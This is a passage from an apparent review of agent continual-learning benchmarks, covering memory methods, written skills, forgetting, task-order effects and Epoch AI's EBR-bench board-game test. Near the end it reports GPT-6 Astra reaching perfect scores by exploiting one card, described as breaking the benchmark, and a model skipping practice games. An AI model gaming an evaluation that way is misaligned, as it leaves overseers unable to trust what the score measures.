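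*EmbodiedCLBench* (2026) applies a similar design to agents that act in physical or simulated surroundings. Before each of 100 advanced tasks, the agent completes two related basic ones. The benchmark uses success on the advanced tasks as a direct measure of continual learning. A more useful measure is how much that success improves over the benchmark's other condition, in which the agent attempts the advanced task with no learning phase.

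### Plasticity, stability and generalisation

AgentCL reports results for a first pass through the stream, a second pass, and held-out tasks that are not in the stream. The first pass can show *plasticity*, or how much the agent benefits from new experience as it works. The second can show *stability*, or whether earlier experience remains useful after the agent has stored everything else. The held-out tasks can show *generalisation*, or whether the experience helps on new tasks. All three are easiest to interpret as gains over the same agent without memory.

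Continual Learning Bench uses the words "stability" and "plasticity" for different calculations, so its figures aren't comparable with these.

The second pass needs some care, because an agent may simply remember its answers from the first. Even so, Shu and colleagues' leading scores were no higher the second time: 64.6% against 66.7% in programming, and 89% against 90% in research. (PATH-Bench looks more closely at whether later experience undoes earlier gains.)

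### Results in programming, research and reasoning

These first-pass programming scores, in per cent, come from *Code Generation on CodeEval-Pro BigCodeBench-Lite-Pro and HumanEval-Pro (1st Pass)*, a page on Wizwand, a website that collects benchmark results. ReAct is a plain agent that keeps nothing between tasks, and the others are memory methods.

| Method | Compositional stream | Naive stream |
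|---|---|---|
| MemProbe | 66.7 | 43.1 |
| ExpRAG | 62.5 | 39.6 |
| ReMem | 58.3 | 41.7 |
| DC-RS | 48.6 | 35.4 |
| ReAct (no memory) | 44.8 | 44.8 |
| LangMem | 44.4 | 39.6 |
| Mem0 | 43.8 | 43.8 |
| AWM | 39.6 | 44.5 |

On the compositional stream, MemProbe beat the plain agent by 22 points and Mem0 by 23, but on the naive stream, no memory method beat the plain agent. A reader who saw only the naive stream results would conclude that memory is useless for programming and that MemProbe is about as good as Mem0.

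The naive stream also serves as a control, because MemProbe had stored experience there too and that experience didn't help. Its gain on the compositional stream therefore seems to come from the content of its memory rather than from having old text in the context.

Small differences in the table mean little, because most scores are multiples of 1/48, which suggests about 48 problems worth roughly two points each. But AWM's result is striking, because it scored five points below the plain agent on the stream designed to make memory useful.

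The table omits one comparison, which seems to give the agent the solution to the base problem. The agent scored 59.0% in that comparison, lower than with either MemProbe or ExpRAG. Either those methods carried over something beyond the partial solution, such as how to use a particular programming library, or the difference is due to chance on a few problems.

The research tasks come from BrowseComp+, where agents answer hard questions by searching a collection of documents. According to Wizwand's page on complex tasks, the best score was 90% on the compositional stream and 55% on the naive one. Without a plain agent's score on each stream, we can't attribute that whole gap to memory, because one set of questions may be easier.

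Memory helped much less in ScienceWorld, a text-based virtual world with tasks such as growing a plant. On the naive stream, Wizwand's ScienceWorld page lists a success rate of 66.7% for MemProbe, 64.4% for the plain agent, and about 59% for ReMem and ExpRAG. On the "block" stream, which presumably groups similar tasks together, Wizwand lists MemProbe at 60%, four points below the plain agent, while ReMem and ExpRAG tied with the plain agent.

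Results on held-out tasks were also modest. Programming accuracy reached 71.7% after a compositional stream and 70.8% after a naive one, so the reusable material in the compositional stream made almost no difference. Shu and colleagues found that gains were often limited in the naive and held-out settings and that memory sometimes made agents worse. Current agents can reuse a solution that fits the next problem, but these results give little evidence that practice improved their general programming ability.

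### Storing interactions, insights or skills

Shu and colleagues built a memory method, MemProbe, to investigate such differences. It stores *interactions* (records of what happened), *insights* (general lessons) and *skills* (procedures). From the headphones mistake, the shop's agent might store the whole exchange with its colleague, the lesson that units can differ between tables, and steps for checking the units. MemProbe also filters out unreliable experiences before they enter its long-term memory.

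MemProbe's overall score doesn't show how much each of the three, or the filter, contributed, but the other methods' results offer a hint. In programming, ExpRAG, which retrieves records of similar past tasks, did nearly as well as MemProbe, while AWM, which extracts general workflows from past work, did worst. This makes sense if the later problem needs code from the earlier one, which a general workflow leaves out. The ranking could easily reverse on tasks where only the procedure carries over.

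A fairer test would vary what the agent stores and hold everything else constant. *Discovery Foundation Models* (2026) proposes such a test for scientific research, comparing agents that store nothing, facts alone, full records, successful solutions, or one of two kinds of skill memory. The test would also control for extra computation and for near-duplicates of earlier problems, since the effects of either can be mistaken for learning.

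### Near transfer: using a written skill on new cases

*Near transfer* means applying the same procedure to new data, as when the shop's agent learns to fill in a refund form for headphones and then fills one in for a kettle. *Far transfer* means applying the same principle in a different domain, as when the agent's trouble with cents and dollars leads it to check the units of drug doses at a hospital.

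*SkillLearnBench* (Zhong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests near transfer with written skills, which are documents that explain when to use a procedure, what steps to follow and what the agent needs to know. The benchmark has 20 tasks, such as filling in court forms or checking software for vulnerable components, with 100 cases in total. For each task, a model is given the instructions and one case, and writes skills from them. A separate agent, always based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, then uses those skills on every case of that task.

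Six models wrote skills in four ways. In *one-shot* generation, the model wrote them in a single pass. With *self-feedback*, it tried its skills and revised them once. With *teacher feedback*, it could question a teacher that had access to a human-written skill but didn't reveal it. With *Skill Creator*, it followed a structured writing procedure adapted from one by Anthropic.

| Skill | Cases solved, % |
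|---|---|
| None | 10.2 |
| One-shot | 30.4 |
| Self-feedback | 31.1 |
| Teacher feedback | 27.5 |
| Skill Creator | 27.3 |
| Human-written | 74.5 |

The figures for the four methods are averages over the six models. To compare them with the human result, divide each gain by the gain from human-written skills:

share of the gap closed = (score with learned skill − score with no skill) / (score with human skill − score with no skill)

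For self-feedback this is 20.9 / 64.3, or about a third. The best combination, one-shot skills from Claude Sonnet 4.6, solved 38.8% and closed about 45% of the gap. More capable models did not reliably write better skills.

The gap is this large partly because Zhong and colleagues kept only tasks that an agent without a skill failed at least half the time and that a human-written skill made solvable. In ordinary work, where many tasks need no special instructions, both kinds of skill would matter less.

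Near transfer worked, in the sense that a useful skill stayed useful. Accuracy on new cases was about the same as on the original one, or slightly better. The failures came from the models putting too little into their skills to begin with. On average, the learned skills covered only 37% to 41% of the key points that a language-model judge looked for, compared with 93% for human-written ones. A third of the human-written skills also included working scripts, whereas almost all the learned ones contained only instructions.

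Seeing more examples didn't fix this. In a small experiment on office tasks, the skills Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote after seeing one example solved 57% of cases, while those it wrote after seeing three solved 23%. Zhong and colleagues think the extra examples led the model to write broader, vaguer advice.

A learned skill can also make the agent perform worse. On two tasks, tidying files and simulating temperatures, the agent solved 16.7% of cases without a skill and between 4% and 15% with learned ones. The agent may also fail to use a good skill. It invoked only 60% of the skills written with teacher feedback, compared with 84% of those from Skill Creator, but it solved no more cases with the Skill Creator skills.

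### Outside feedback and self-correction

Zhong and colleagues conclude that outside feedback improves skills while repeated self-feedback makes them drift. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 revise its skills over four rounds. With self-feedback, accuracy rose briefly, then fell sharply, and the agent's actions moved further from those of a successful run. With teacher feedback, accuracy rose steadily through the fourth round. Their conclusion is plausible because a model that rereads its own work has no new source of information about what it missed.

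But the experiment covered only one model and three office tasks, with a total of 17 cases. In the main comparison, which allowed fewer revisions, teacher feedback scored lower than self-feedback on average. It scored higher for all three Claude models and Gemini 3 Flash, but much lower for the other two Gemini models. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for instance, scored 38.0% with self-feedback and 17.8% with teacher feedback, and the agent did not use more than half of the skills the teacher had helped write.

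The teacher also knew a correct procedure, which most colleagues or customers can't offer. The evidence supports giving agents good outside information, but it doesn't show that every outside comment helps.

### Skills that build up over 100 tasks

SkillLearnBench tests each task's skills separately, so an agent never has to manage a growing collection of skills. *ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 100 tasks in a row in each of five fields: law, finance, healthcare, office work and mathematics. After every task, the agent received feedback and could write new skills or revise old ones. The paper compared these runs with independent runs, which cleared the history and skills before each task.

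The tasks run from easy to hard. In finance, for example, they go from basic calculation through market analysis to strategic decisions. A language model judged which tasks might help with others, and human reviewers agreed with 89% of the 400 judgments they checked. About 70% of the eligible tasks required at least one core skill that had come up earlier. But the ordering itself added only a little. Over a window of five tasks, earlier work covered 25.7% of the skills needed, compared with 20.4% in a random order.

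Experience raised the average score in 13 of 15 combinations of model and field, by 0.071 on a scale from 0 to 1. On tasks where both runs produced valid answers, GPT-5.3-Codex improved the most (0.098), followed by GPT-4o (0.077) and Claude Opus 4.7 (0.058). Opus had the best average without experience but improved less than both GPT models.

To find out whether the written skills were responsible, Guan and colleagues added a condition in which the agent kept its history and feedback but could not write skills. They ran it with two models in three fields:

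| Condition | Average score |
|---|---|
| Independent runs | 0.469 |
| History and feedback only | 0.585 |
| History, feedback and written skills | 0.582 |

Having agents write skills gave no benefit on average. On tasks that demanded an exact answer, it did better than history alone in five of six comparisons and tied in the other, but on open-ended tasks history alone did better in five of six. A written procedure seems to keep an agent consistent but make it somewhat less flexible. GPT-4o accumulated more skills than GPT-5.3-Codex but used them less often, so the size of a skill library is a poor measure of learning.

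Some of the improvement may come from feedback teaching the model what form of answer the marking expects, rather than from transfer of a skill. In healthcare, GPT-5.3-Codex went from 32% to 86% on exact-answer questions, with or without written skills. That would be a large gain in medical ability from a few dozen tasks. Knowing the expected form of answer is useful on the job, but it isn't medical ability. A control like AgentCL's naive stream, with the same answer formats but unrelated content, could separate the two effects.

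### Far transfer

ContinualSkillBench tests broader transfer than SkillLearnBench because its tasks come from different sources and require different kinds of answers. But each sequence stays within one field, so an agent never has to apply what it learned in law to finance. The benchmark therefore tests near transfer and some transfer between related tasks, but not far transfer. AgentCL's programming stream also mainly tests near transfer, since an agent can use the earlier solution directly in the later problem.

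*CLIN* (2023) had already shown some transfer between tasks with an agent that kept a written memory in ScienceWorld. The agent's earlier experience raised its first-attempt score by 4 points in new environments and by 13 points on new tasks. Further practice, with continued memory updates, added another 17 points in the new environments and 7 on the new tasks. The new tasks were still set in ScienceWorld, so they could share objects and rules with the earlier ones.

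A test of far transfer has to change the subject and keep the underlying problem. *Discovery Foundation Models* proposes tasks for research agents that move a familiar type of problem into another field. It also proposes tasks where the agent should not use a strategy it has learned, to catch agents that apply their strategies indiscriminately. For the shop's agent, a fair test would include some hospital records that mix milligrams and micrograms and others that all use one unit. The agent should convert the doses in the mixed records, leave the others alone, and score higher than a copy that never saw the headphones.

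## PATH-Bench: whether later experience undoes earlier gains in agents

AgentCL retests an agent only after it has stored everything else, so it can't show when a gain disappeared or what removed it. Unlike the losses in ForgetBench, these losses can happen without any change to the weights. For example, the shop agent's note about leaving cancelled orders out of refund figures can become useless in several ways as the agent gains more experience.

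### How an agent with fixed weights forgets

The agent may overwrite the note and lose details, since many agents rewrite their notes after every task to keep them short. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 the correct solutions to 19 visual puzzles it had already solved without notes, and had it write notes from them. When it updated the notes after each puzzle, its accuracy on those same puzzles fell to 52.6% by the tenth round. When it wrote notes on all the puzzles at once, accuracy stayed at 100%.

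The fall from 100% partly reflects the choice of puzzles, since a model that solves a puzzle once may fail it the next time. Ten runs on a larger set of 33 puzzles give a fairer estimate. Average accuracy was 58.5% without notes, 55.1% after one round of updates and 38.5% after ten. In a longer test, an agent that rewrote its notes in place scored 43.2%. One that could add and delete notes but not rewrite them scored 64%, and one that kept the full records scored 76.6%.

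A search can also miss an intact note because other notes rank above it. Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Controlled Memory Interference in Continual LLM Agents*, added eight memories to an agent's store and checked whether an embedding search still placed the needed one in its top three. It did in 92% of cases when the added memories were neutral, 82% when they were unrelated to the task, and 48% when they repeated earlier history. The kind of memory mattered more than the amount. In this experiment, old memories mainly kept newer ones from being retrieved, which is a failure of knowledge updating, but new notes could presumably do the same to an old one.

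Finally, the agent may replace the note with a general rule that is wrong for the old task. The shop's agent might merge several notes into "always leave out cancelled orders", then apply that rule when someone asks how many orders customers cancel. Zhang and colleagues saw this in a simulated household, where overly general lessons led the agent to confuse putting an object away with cleaning it first and then putting it away.

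Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Is One Score Enough?* that forgetting generally grew as memory updates accumulated, even with methods that raised overall accuracy. Part of that growth may be noise, because they measured forgetting as the drop from the best score so far.

### Building helpful and hindering histories

Filling in a whole accuracy matrix requires many agent runs. *PATH-Bench*, from August 2026, instead retests a single task, the probe, while the agent works through other tasks that should help or hinder its performance on the probe. AgentCL also controls what an agent can reuse from earlier tasks in later ones, but it doesn't include task histories designed to hurt performance.

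The researchers took 120 programming tasks from BigCodeBench and 120 tool-use tasks from WildToolBench, leaving out those that strong models had already mastered. To find out how one task affects another, they gave a model the first task as a worked example:

effect of task i on task j = score on j with i as an example − score on j with no example

Three models each did this five times for every pair and voted on whether the example helped, hindered or made no difference. Each pair got the label that at least two models chose, and PATH-Bench leaves out pairs on which all three disagreed.

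Individual labels are not very reliable. About 86% of the programming pairs received a majority label, but three models voting at random would produce a majority 78% of the time. The published agreement rates imply that all three models agreed on only about 29% of the labelled programming pairs, compared with 14% for random votes. The labels are more reliable in groups. Three to twelve "helpful" examples together raised a model's programming score by 9 to 14 points, and as many "hindering" ones lowered it by 10 to 16.

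Each sequence starts with the probe, before the agent has any experience. The agent then does five helpful tasks and attempts the probe again. It then does 100 more tasks, attempting the probe every 6 to 12 tasks. In a mostly helpful history, 70% of those 100 tasks should help with the probe, and in a mostly hindering one, 70% should hinder. The agent stores nothing from the probe, so it can't memorise the answer.

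The benchmark reports average performance over all the tasks, along with three measures based on the probe alone:

forward transfer = mean of (later score − first score)

backward transfer = mean of max(0, later score − second score)

forgetting = mean of max(0, second score − later score)

"Later" covers every attempt after the second. An agent whose score merely fluctuates will show both backward transfer and forgetting, because the formulas count rises and falls separately. But backward transfer minus forgetting is the average net change since the second attempt, so the three measures also reveal how much the agent gained from the five helpful tasks:

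initial gain = forward transfer − backward transfer + forgetting

### Immediate gains and lasting ones

The researchers tested eight agents, all based on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on 50 sequences for each type of history and ran each sequence five times. These are the programming results under mostly hindering histories, in percentage points. The initial gains and shares retained are calculated here from the published scores.

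| Agent | What it stores | Initial gain | Average later gain | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-M3 RAG | Records of past tasks | 20.0 | 5.1 | 25% |
| HippoRAG-v2 | A knowledge graph | 17.2 | 7.0 | 41% |
| CLIN | Rules about causes and effects | 16.8 | 7.0 | 42% |
| SimpleMem | Condensed records | 11.6 | 5.8 | 50% |
| MemRL | Records rated by usefulness | 8.0 | 5.4 | 67% |
| AutoSkill | Skills | 7.2 | 6.7 | 93% |
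| AWM | Workflows | −1.2 | −8.4 | – |
| SkillClaw | Skills | −1.2 | −4.7 | – |

Immediate transfer was a poor guide to retention. On the second attempt, BGE-M3 RAG, which only retrieves similar past work, gained the most from the five helpful tasks, but it later lost three quarters of that gain. Its average later gain was the smallest of the six agents that had initially improved. AutoSkill initially gained about a third as much as BGE-M3 RAG and kept nearly all of it.

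Noise can produce a weaker version of this pattern, because an agent that happens to do well on the second attempt shows both a larger gain and a larger loss. With 250 runs per agent, noise probably doesn't explain a fall of 15 points.

In programming, five of the eight agents drifted below their second-attempt scores even after mostly helpful experience.

The tool-use results provide little evidence about retention, because the agents gained almost nothing from the five helpful tasks, which changed their probe scores by between −3.0 and +1.1 points. The forgetting scores of 2 to 6 points in tool use may therefore be mostly fluctuation.

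The agent with the best average performance differed between programming and tool use. In programming, AutoSkill came first under mostly helpful histories, with 73.9% against 70.2% for the model without memory. In tool use, CLIN came first with 46.3% against 42.8% for the model without memory, and AutoSkill scored slightly below that baseline. The researchers conclude that detailed experience suits single-step programming tasks, while general rules suit longer interactions. That fits most of the agents, though AutoSkill's skills are themselves a generalised form of experience.

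A smaller programming experiment varied the order of helpful and hindering tasks more directly. Each agent attempted the probe, did five tasks, attempted it again, did five more and attempted it a third time. Five helpful tasks at the start improved the next attempt for all eight agents, but five of them lost part of that gain after the hindering tasks that followed. When the hindering tasks came first, seven agents recovered after the helpful ones. Recent experience seems to matter more than total experience, which could be a problem for agents that rarely use a skill.

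### Selective experience use

The researchers' remedy, Selective Experience Use, filters what the agent reads from memory without changing what is stored. Before each task, a model compares the retrieved material with the task and keeps it, shortens it to the useful part, or drops it. In the earlier example, it should drop the rule about cancelled orders when the question is about cancellations.

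They added the filter to HippoRAG-v2, AWM and AutoSkill on 20 of the sequences for each condition. Forgetting fell by 0.5 to 16.8 points in all 12 combinations of agent, type of work and history. Forward transfer rose in 10 of the 12 combinations, and average performance rose in 8.

The large reductions in forgetting overstate the filter's benefit. Under mostly hindering histories in programming, AWM's forgetting fell by 13.1 points, but its forward transfer rose by only 1.7. By the formula above, its initial gain was 12 points lower with the filter, so the agent forgot less mainly because it had gained less to begin with. Similarly, HippoRAG-v2's forgetting fell by 16.8 points while its forward transfer rose by 3.3. The filter can also discard useful experience. AutoSkill's average performance in programming fell by 2 to 3 points with it.

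Every agent and the filter used the same underlying model. A stronger model might ignore irrelevant notes without help, or might filter them better, so these results may not hold for other models.

### Retesting agents that change themselves

Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?*, looked at more parts of the agent. They let its workflow (the steps and instructions it follows), skills, weights or memory change in response to new tasks, then retested old ones. They compared ordinary updating with versions designed to protect old abilities:

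| What changes | New tasks | Old tasks retested | Ordinary updating | With protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workflow | Complex customer service | Simple customer service | 41.8% | 52.8% |
| Skills | Geometry, then number theory | Algebra | 82.6% | 84.4% |
| Weights | Biochemistry, then dentistry | Anatomy | 68.9% | 70.3% |
| Memory | Geometry | Three other areas of mathematics | 81.6% | 83.3% |

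The workflow result comes from GPT-5.1, the skills result from GPT-4o mini, and the weights result from Llama 3.2 3B. The memory result is the average across GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 nano.

The protection differs for each part. For workflows, it gives the goals and constraints that worked on the simple tasks to the model that rewrites the workflows. For skills, it merges similar entries instead of deleting the least used. For memory, it protects notes that have repeatedly been useful. For weights, it penalises changes to those that matter most for earlier tasks.

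All these scores were measured after the new learning, so the gap between the columns doesn't show how much was forgotten. For memory, Yu and colleagues also report the score before the new learning, which was 83.9%. Ordinary updating lowered it by 2.3 points, or fewer than five problems in each set of 200, and protection reduced the loss to 0.6 points.

The workflow gap is larger but amounts to eight of 68 simple tasks. Ordinary updating kept adding checks, which sometimes rejected good actions. The protected workflow also did better on the new, complex tasks (33.4% versus 23.9%). The unprotected workflow may therefore just be worse at both kinds of task, rather than having lost old abilities in exchange for new ones.

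### Why one run of one order is weak evidence

Yu and colleagues used one fixed order for each part of the agent and a single random seed for memory, so a different order might have given a different result. PATH-Bench reports a preliminary study in which four agents received the same 50 tasks in two orders. CLIN had the best average performance in one order and the worst in the other.

Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* that task order could determine whether memory seemed to help. They tested ReasoningBank, which saves lessons from successes and failures, on web tasks. In the usual order, it scored 1.5 points higher than the same agent without memory, a difference that could be due to chance. In shuffled orders, it scored 4.5 points lower. The usual order starts with easier tasks, which may let the agent collect sound lessons before it faces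 harder ones.

In one PATH-Bench example, a map website failed to load, so an agent estimated the distance between two places with a formula for the shortest path across a sphere. These estimates were occasionally close enough to count as correct, so the agent saved the method and reused it on later tasks. The earlier the agent saved the method, the more often it retrieved it.

A tester who can do only a few runs should use a different task order for each, because repeating one order doesn't reduce the error that comes from the order itself. *Memory as a Controlled Process* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 1.8 points from task order and 1.1 from the model's random sampling on one benchmark. If the two are independent, the average of ten runs in one order still has a typical error of about 1.8 points, while the average of five runs in five different orders has a typical error of about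 0.9.

Order doesn't always matter this much. In *Bayesian-Agent* (2026), reordering 80 tasks changed accuracy only from 85.0% to 83.8%, a difference of one task. *Speculate with Memory* (2026) tested three orders on six benchmarks. Accuracy with one memory setting ranged from 38.0% to 42.4% on one benchmark, but the best memory setting did better than using no memory in every order.

The studies differ considerably in how much they repeated:

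| Study | Orders | Runs of each |
|---|---|---|
| *PATH-Bench*, main test | 50 sequences per type of history | 5 |
| *PATH-Bench*, preliminary study | 2 | 3 |
| Ye and colleagues | 3 | 3 |
| *Memory as a Controlled Process* | 5 | 1 |
| Yu and colleagues | 1 for each part of the agent | 1 for memory |

The 50 sequences in PATH-Bench differ in their tasks as well as in task order, so they are better evidence for the benchmark's averages than for the effect of order.

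Even without memory, an agent may solve a task on one run and fail it on the next, so a forgetting test also needs a control that reruns the agent without memory. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) found that existing memory methods turned successes into failures about as often as these reruns did, or more often, so some apparent forgetting is ordinary inconsistency. But when the agent consistently solved a task without memory and failed it with memory, 52% of the failures traced back to a stored item that the agent had followed.

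A deployed agent goes through its tasks only once, in one order, so the spread of results matters as well as the average. On one group of 180 website tasks, Ye and colleagues found that the best and worst of three runs without memory differed by 4.4 points. With ReasoningBank, the gap was 7.8 points, even though the tasks came in the same order each time.

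## EBR-bench: a test that found no learning in July 2026 and some by October

AgentCL and PATH-Bench control which tasks an agent does before a test. A simpler way to look for learning is to give an agent the same task repeatedly and see whether it improves. The research organisation Epoch AI did this for EBR-bench, using the board game Earthborne Rangers.

### Why an obscure board game

In Earthborne Rangers, a player explores a wilderness, overcoming obstacles and pursuing objectives. Epoch AI wanted a game that models would play badly at first but could plausibly get better at. Earthborne Rangers is fairly obscure, so models are unlikely to have memorised good strategies in training. It consists almost entirely of cards and needs little spatial reasoning, so trouble with images is unlikely to explain a low score. An experienced human takes two to four hours to play the part that Epoch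 uses and may need dozens of playthroughs to master the game.

Prior knowledge is harder to rule out with a famous game. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe another Epoch test, which uses the video game Slay the Spire. Models know a lot about the game, which is nearly a decade old, so the researchers also tested them on its 2026 sequel to check that the scores didn't come solely from this knowledge.

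A playthrough of EBR-bench covers the first five in-game days of a campaign that lasts 20 to 25. According to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, players can complete up to 21 objectives in that time, including missions, rewards and notable story events. The agent gets the rules, a map and a tool for looking up cards, but it must find out for itself which achievements count.

The context fills up several times during a playthrough, so the agent also has a folder for notes, its only reliable way to keep specific details through compaction.

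### Flat scores in July

In the July tests, only the last fifth of the playthroughs counted towards the score. The agents knew this, so they were free to experiment in the earlier ones. Over 30 playthroughs, the scores of Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 stayed roughly flat, far below an expert human's 20 objectives. The models were still fairly good for beginners, since Epoch AI guessed that a new human player would complete between 0 and 8 objectives on the first attempt, usually towards the lower end.

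Gemini 3.1 Pro didn't use all its practice. It ended playthroughs 21 to 24 as quickly as possible to get to the ones that were scored.

The models' main tactical weakness was managing *fatigue*, the game's version of damage. Each point of fatigue removes a card from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck is empty. An expert takes about 0.6 fatigue per round, and a player choosing at random takes 3.5. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both took 2.1, often because they pursued an objective without first dealing with the creatures and obstacles around them.

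Epoch's figures for the length of a day fit a simple formula for a 24-card deck, in which the player uses up one card per round in addition to those lost to fatigue:

rounds per day = 24 / (1 + fatigue per round)

This gives the expert 15 rounds per day, the two models 7.7 and random play 5.3. Over five days, the expert gets about 75 rounds to complete objectives and the models about 39. If the models had learned to avoid half a point of fatigue per round, they would have gained about one and a half rounds per day. They had 30 games to learn this, and the rounds they lost to fatigue were visible in every game.

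The models also experimented very little with their decks. A player builds a deck before each playthrough, and the strongest deck may allow twice the score of the weakest. Epoch sorted decks into 32 types by the player's choice of background, specialty and role (4 × 4 × 2). In the practice games, each model used one type at least half the time, and some never tried another. Newer models didn't clearly experiment more. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.1 tried four to five times as many decks as Claude Opus 4.8.

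An agent that always plays the same deck can't learn that another is better, however good its notes are. A flat score doesn't show whether the problem is poor exploration or poor retention.

### Self-written notes and expert-written guides

Epoch AI tested how much of the problem lay in the notes by giving the models a strategy guide with all the advice one experienced player could think of. With the guide, the models completed 2 to 3.5 more objectives than in the basic ten-game setup. Epoch considers this a modest effect, since the guide was close to an answer key. Models with good notes still played far below expert level, so bad notes were only part of the problem in July.

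But the guide may have been part of the problem. In late July, Epoch replaced it with a more detailed one that recommends a specific deck and lists the steps to follow during the game. The new guide had a larger effect on scores. General advice, such as dealing with threats before pursuing objectives, leaves the agent to work out what to do each turn. In SkillLearnBench, too, vaguer written skills seemed to help less.

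An agent could plausibly write something like the first guide after enough practice, so that guide is a reasonable standard for judging an agent's own notes. The second guide mostly tests whether an agent can carry out a known plan. An agent that scores 17 with the second guide and 8 with its own notes can play well when told how, but has trouble working out the plan for itself.

### How the learning score works

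On July 27, Epoch introduced a measure that separates learning from the better starts that had raised newer models' scores:

learning score = result of a ten-game run − result of a separate two-game run

The result of a run, which Epoch calls the topline score, is the better of its last two games. In the ten-game run, the agent has eight games to practise. In the two-game run it has none, and its instructions are to score as high as possible immediately. Three invented models show the difference this makes:

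| | Two-game run | Ten-game run | Learning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Newer model with a better start | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Newer model that learns | 6 | 9 | 3 |

Only the last model benefited from practice, but a leaderboard of ten-game results would put both newer models at 9 and suggest that they had made the same progress.

Comparing the last games of the long run with its first ones would have been cheaper for Epoch, but it could have shown improvement in an agent that had learned nothing. An agent that knows its early games don't count may use them to try odd decks, and its scores would then rise once it stopped experimenting.

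The two-game run allows some learning, because the agent can take notes in its first game and use them in its second, whereas the baseline for gain in Continual Learning Bench starts afresh on every problem. A very fast learner might therefore master the game in one playthrough and get a learning score near zero. A strong starter also has little room to improve, since a model that completes 18 objectives in the two-game run can gain at most 3.

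EBR-bench counts the better of two games, so an agent that scores 5 and 11 gets 11, while one that scores 8 twice gets 8, although their averages are equal. If practice leads an agent to take more risks, its learning score may rise even if its typical game doesn't improve.

Chance also affects the difference between two results more than it affects either result alone. If the average for each type of run has a typical error of 0.8 objectives, the difference has a typical error of about 1.1, so a learning score of 1 would be weak evidence of learning and a score of 2 would be suggestive. In September, Epoch cut the number of runs in its larger experiments from ten to five so that it could run more kinds of experiment. All else being equal, that makes the errors about 40% larger.

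### The change by October

In late July, learning scores were indistinguishable from zero or negative, which Epoch AI puts down to poor note-taking. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 completed 5 more objectives with ten games than with two in one experimental setting. Other frontier models had learning scores between 2 and 3. Epoch concludes that models have become modestly better at learning through notes, and it has seen more capable models write better ones. (ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* likewise singles out that model's notes for their precision in a different set of games.)

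This is much stronger evidence of learning than a rise on the leaderboard, because the two-game run removes the benefit of a better start. Five objectives is nearly a quarter of the maximum score and more than the July models gained from an expert's advice.

Opus 5.5's figure is probably somewhat flattering, though, because it is the highest of several results. Since late September, Epoch has planned to run each new model in three settings. The default uses a single agent and bans one very powerful card. The second setting allows the card, and the third bans it but lets the agent direct up to four subagents. Epoch added the subagents after seeing models repeat the same strategies. The subagents can play up to four games at once, so a gain in that setting might come from a wider search, while a gain with the card allowed might come from a single discovery.

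Changes to the test may also account for part of the rise since July. The context length at which compaction starts changed some models' scores by 1 to 3 objectives, about the size of most of the October learning scores. In late July, Epoch let the context grow to about 90% of its maximum before compacting it. GPT-5.5 later scored 13.3 percentage points higher, or nearly 3 objectives, with a limit of 250,000 tokens, while Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower with that limit.

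Some of this effect should cancel out if the long and short runs use the same setting. But a ten-game run goes through many more compactions than a two-game run, so an unsuitable setting could hurt the long run more and hide real learning. Rerunning the July models under the October settings would show how much of the change came from the models.

From late July, Epoch also ran 18-game versions of the test, but it dropped them in September because the extra games cost a lot and had little effect. The models appear to get whatever benefit they can from practice within ten games, when many people would still be improving. Newer models that take better notes may gain more from longer runs.

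### GPT-6 Astra and the overpowered card

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on more than half its attempts by exploiting one card, according to the summary of Benjamin Ou and Avery Yen's October 7 update on Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou* page. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, calls this "a creative way to break" the benchmark. The card lets a player bypass much of the game's strategy and tactics, including managing fatigue and traveling efficiently. Epoch has since banned the card in the default setting and removed it from the reference materials agents can read.

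There is a good case for counting the discovery as learning. The card was a legitimate part of the game, and the best participant in Epoch's human study used it too. Earlier models had played the same card without working out how to exploit it fully. Similarly, an employee who finds a much faster way to do a job that colleagues have done slowly for years has learned something valuable, even if it is only one trick.

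Epoch AI banned the card because it wants to measure learning across the whole game rather than whether a model can find "one weird trick". Once an agent has a perfect score, the benchmark can't show whether it also got better at managing fatigue or choosing a route. Agents may not even have needed to learn the trick from practice, since they can all look up cards and a model that reasons well might spot the combination before its first game.

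A perfect score doesn't show which of these happened, but the learning score could. If Astra exploits the card as often in two-game runs as in ten-game runs, it needs little practice to find the trick. If it usually starts exploiting the card only after several games and then keeps doing so, it is clearly learning from experience and retaining what it learned.

The ban seems reasonable for a test of broad improvement, but removing every strategy a model finds would eventually stop the benchmark from measuring an important kind of learning, the sudden discovery that changes how a model does everything else. Epoch partly avoids this by continuing to test new models with the card allowed.

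The ban hardly affects comparisons with older models. Epoch replaced the scores of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 with results under the ban, and its experiments on several strong models other than Astra found no significant change. Comparisons with people are less fair, because the human study ended before the ban and the person with the best score used the banned card.

### Comparing human and AI learning

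The launch report's human baseline was one near-perfect game by an experienced player. This showed that a high score was possible, but not how quickly people learn. Epoch therefore ran a study from July 15 to August 15 with 15 people from the personal and professional networks of the benchmark's creators. Two dropped out early, and Epoch left them out of the published data.

The participants played through a website with the same game engine and, as far as possible, the same information as the agents. Epoch paid them $30 an hour for up to 60 hours, with a 25% bonus for completing at least 10 objectives ("better than AI") and a 50% bonus for at least 15 ("expert performance"). They had ten games, and the last two counted. They could stop sooner by declaring in advance that their next two games would count, so nobody could wait for a lucky game and then stop.

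Epoch AI calculates learning scores differently for people and models, because a model starts the two-game run with no memory of the ten-game run, but a person can't forget the game. For a person, Epoch subtracts the best result in the first two games from the best result in the last two. Someone who completes 3 and 5 objectives in the first two games and 11 and 14 in the last two gets a learning score of 14 − 5 = 9.

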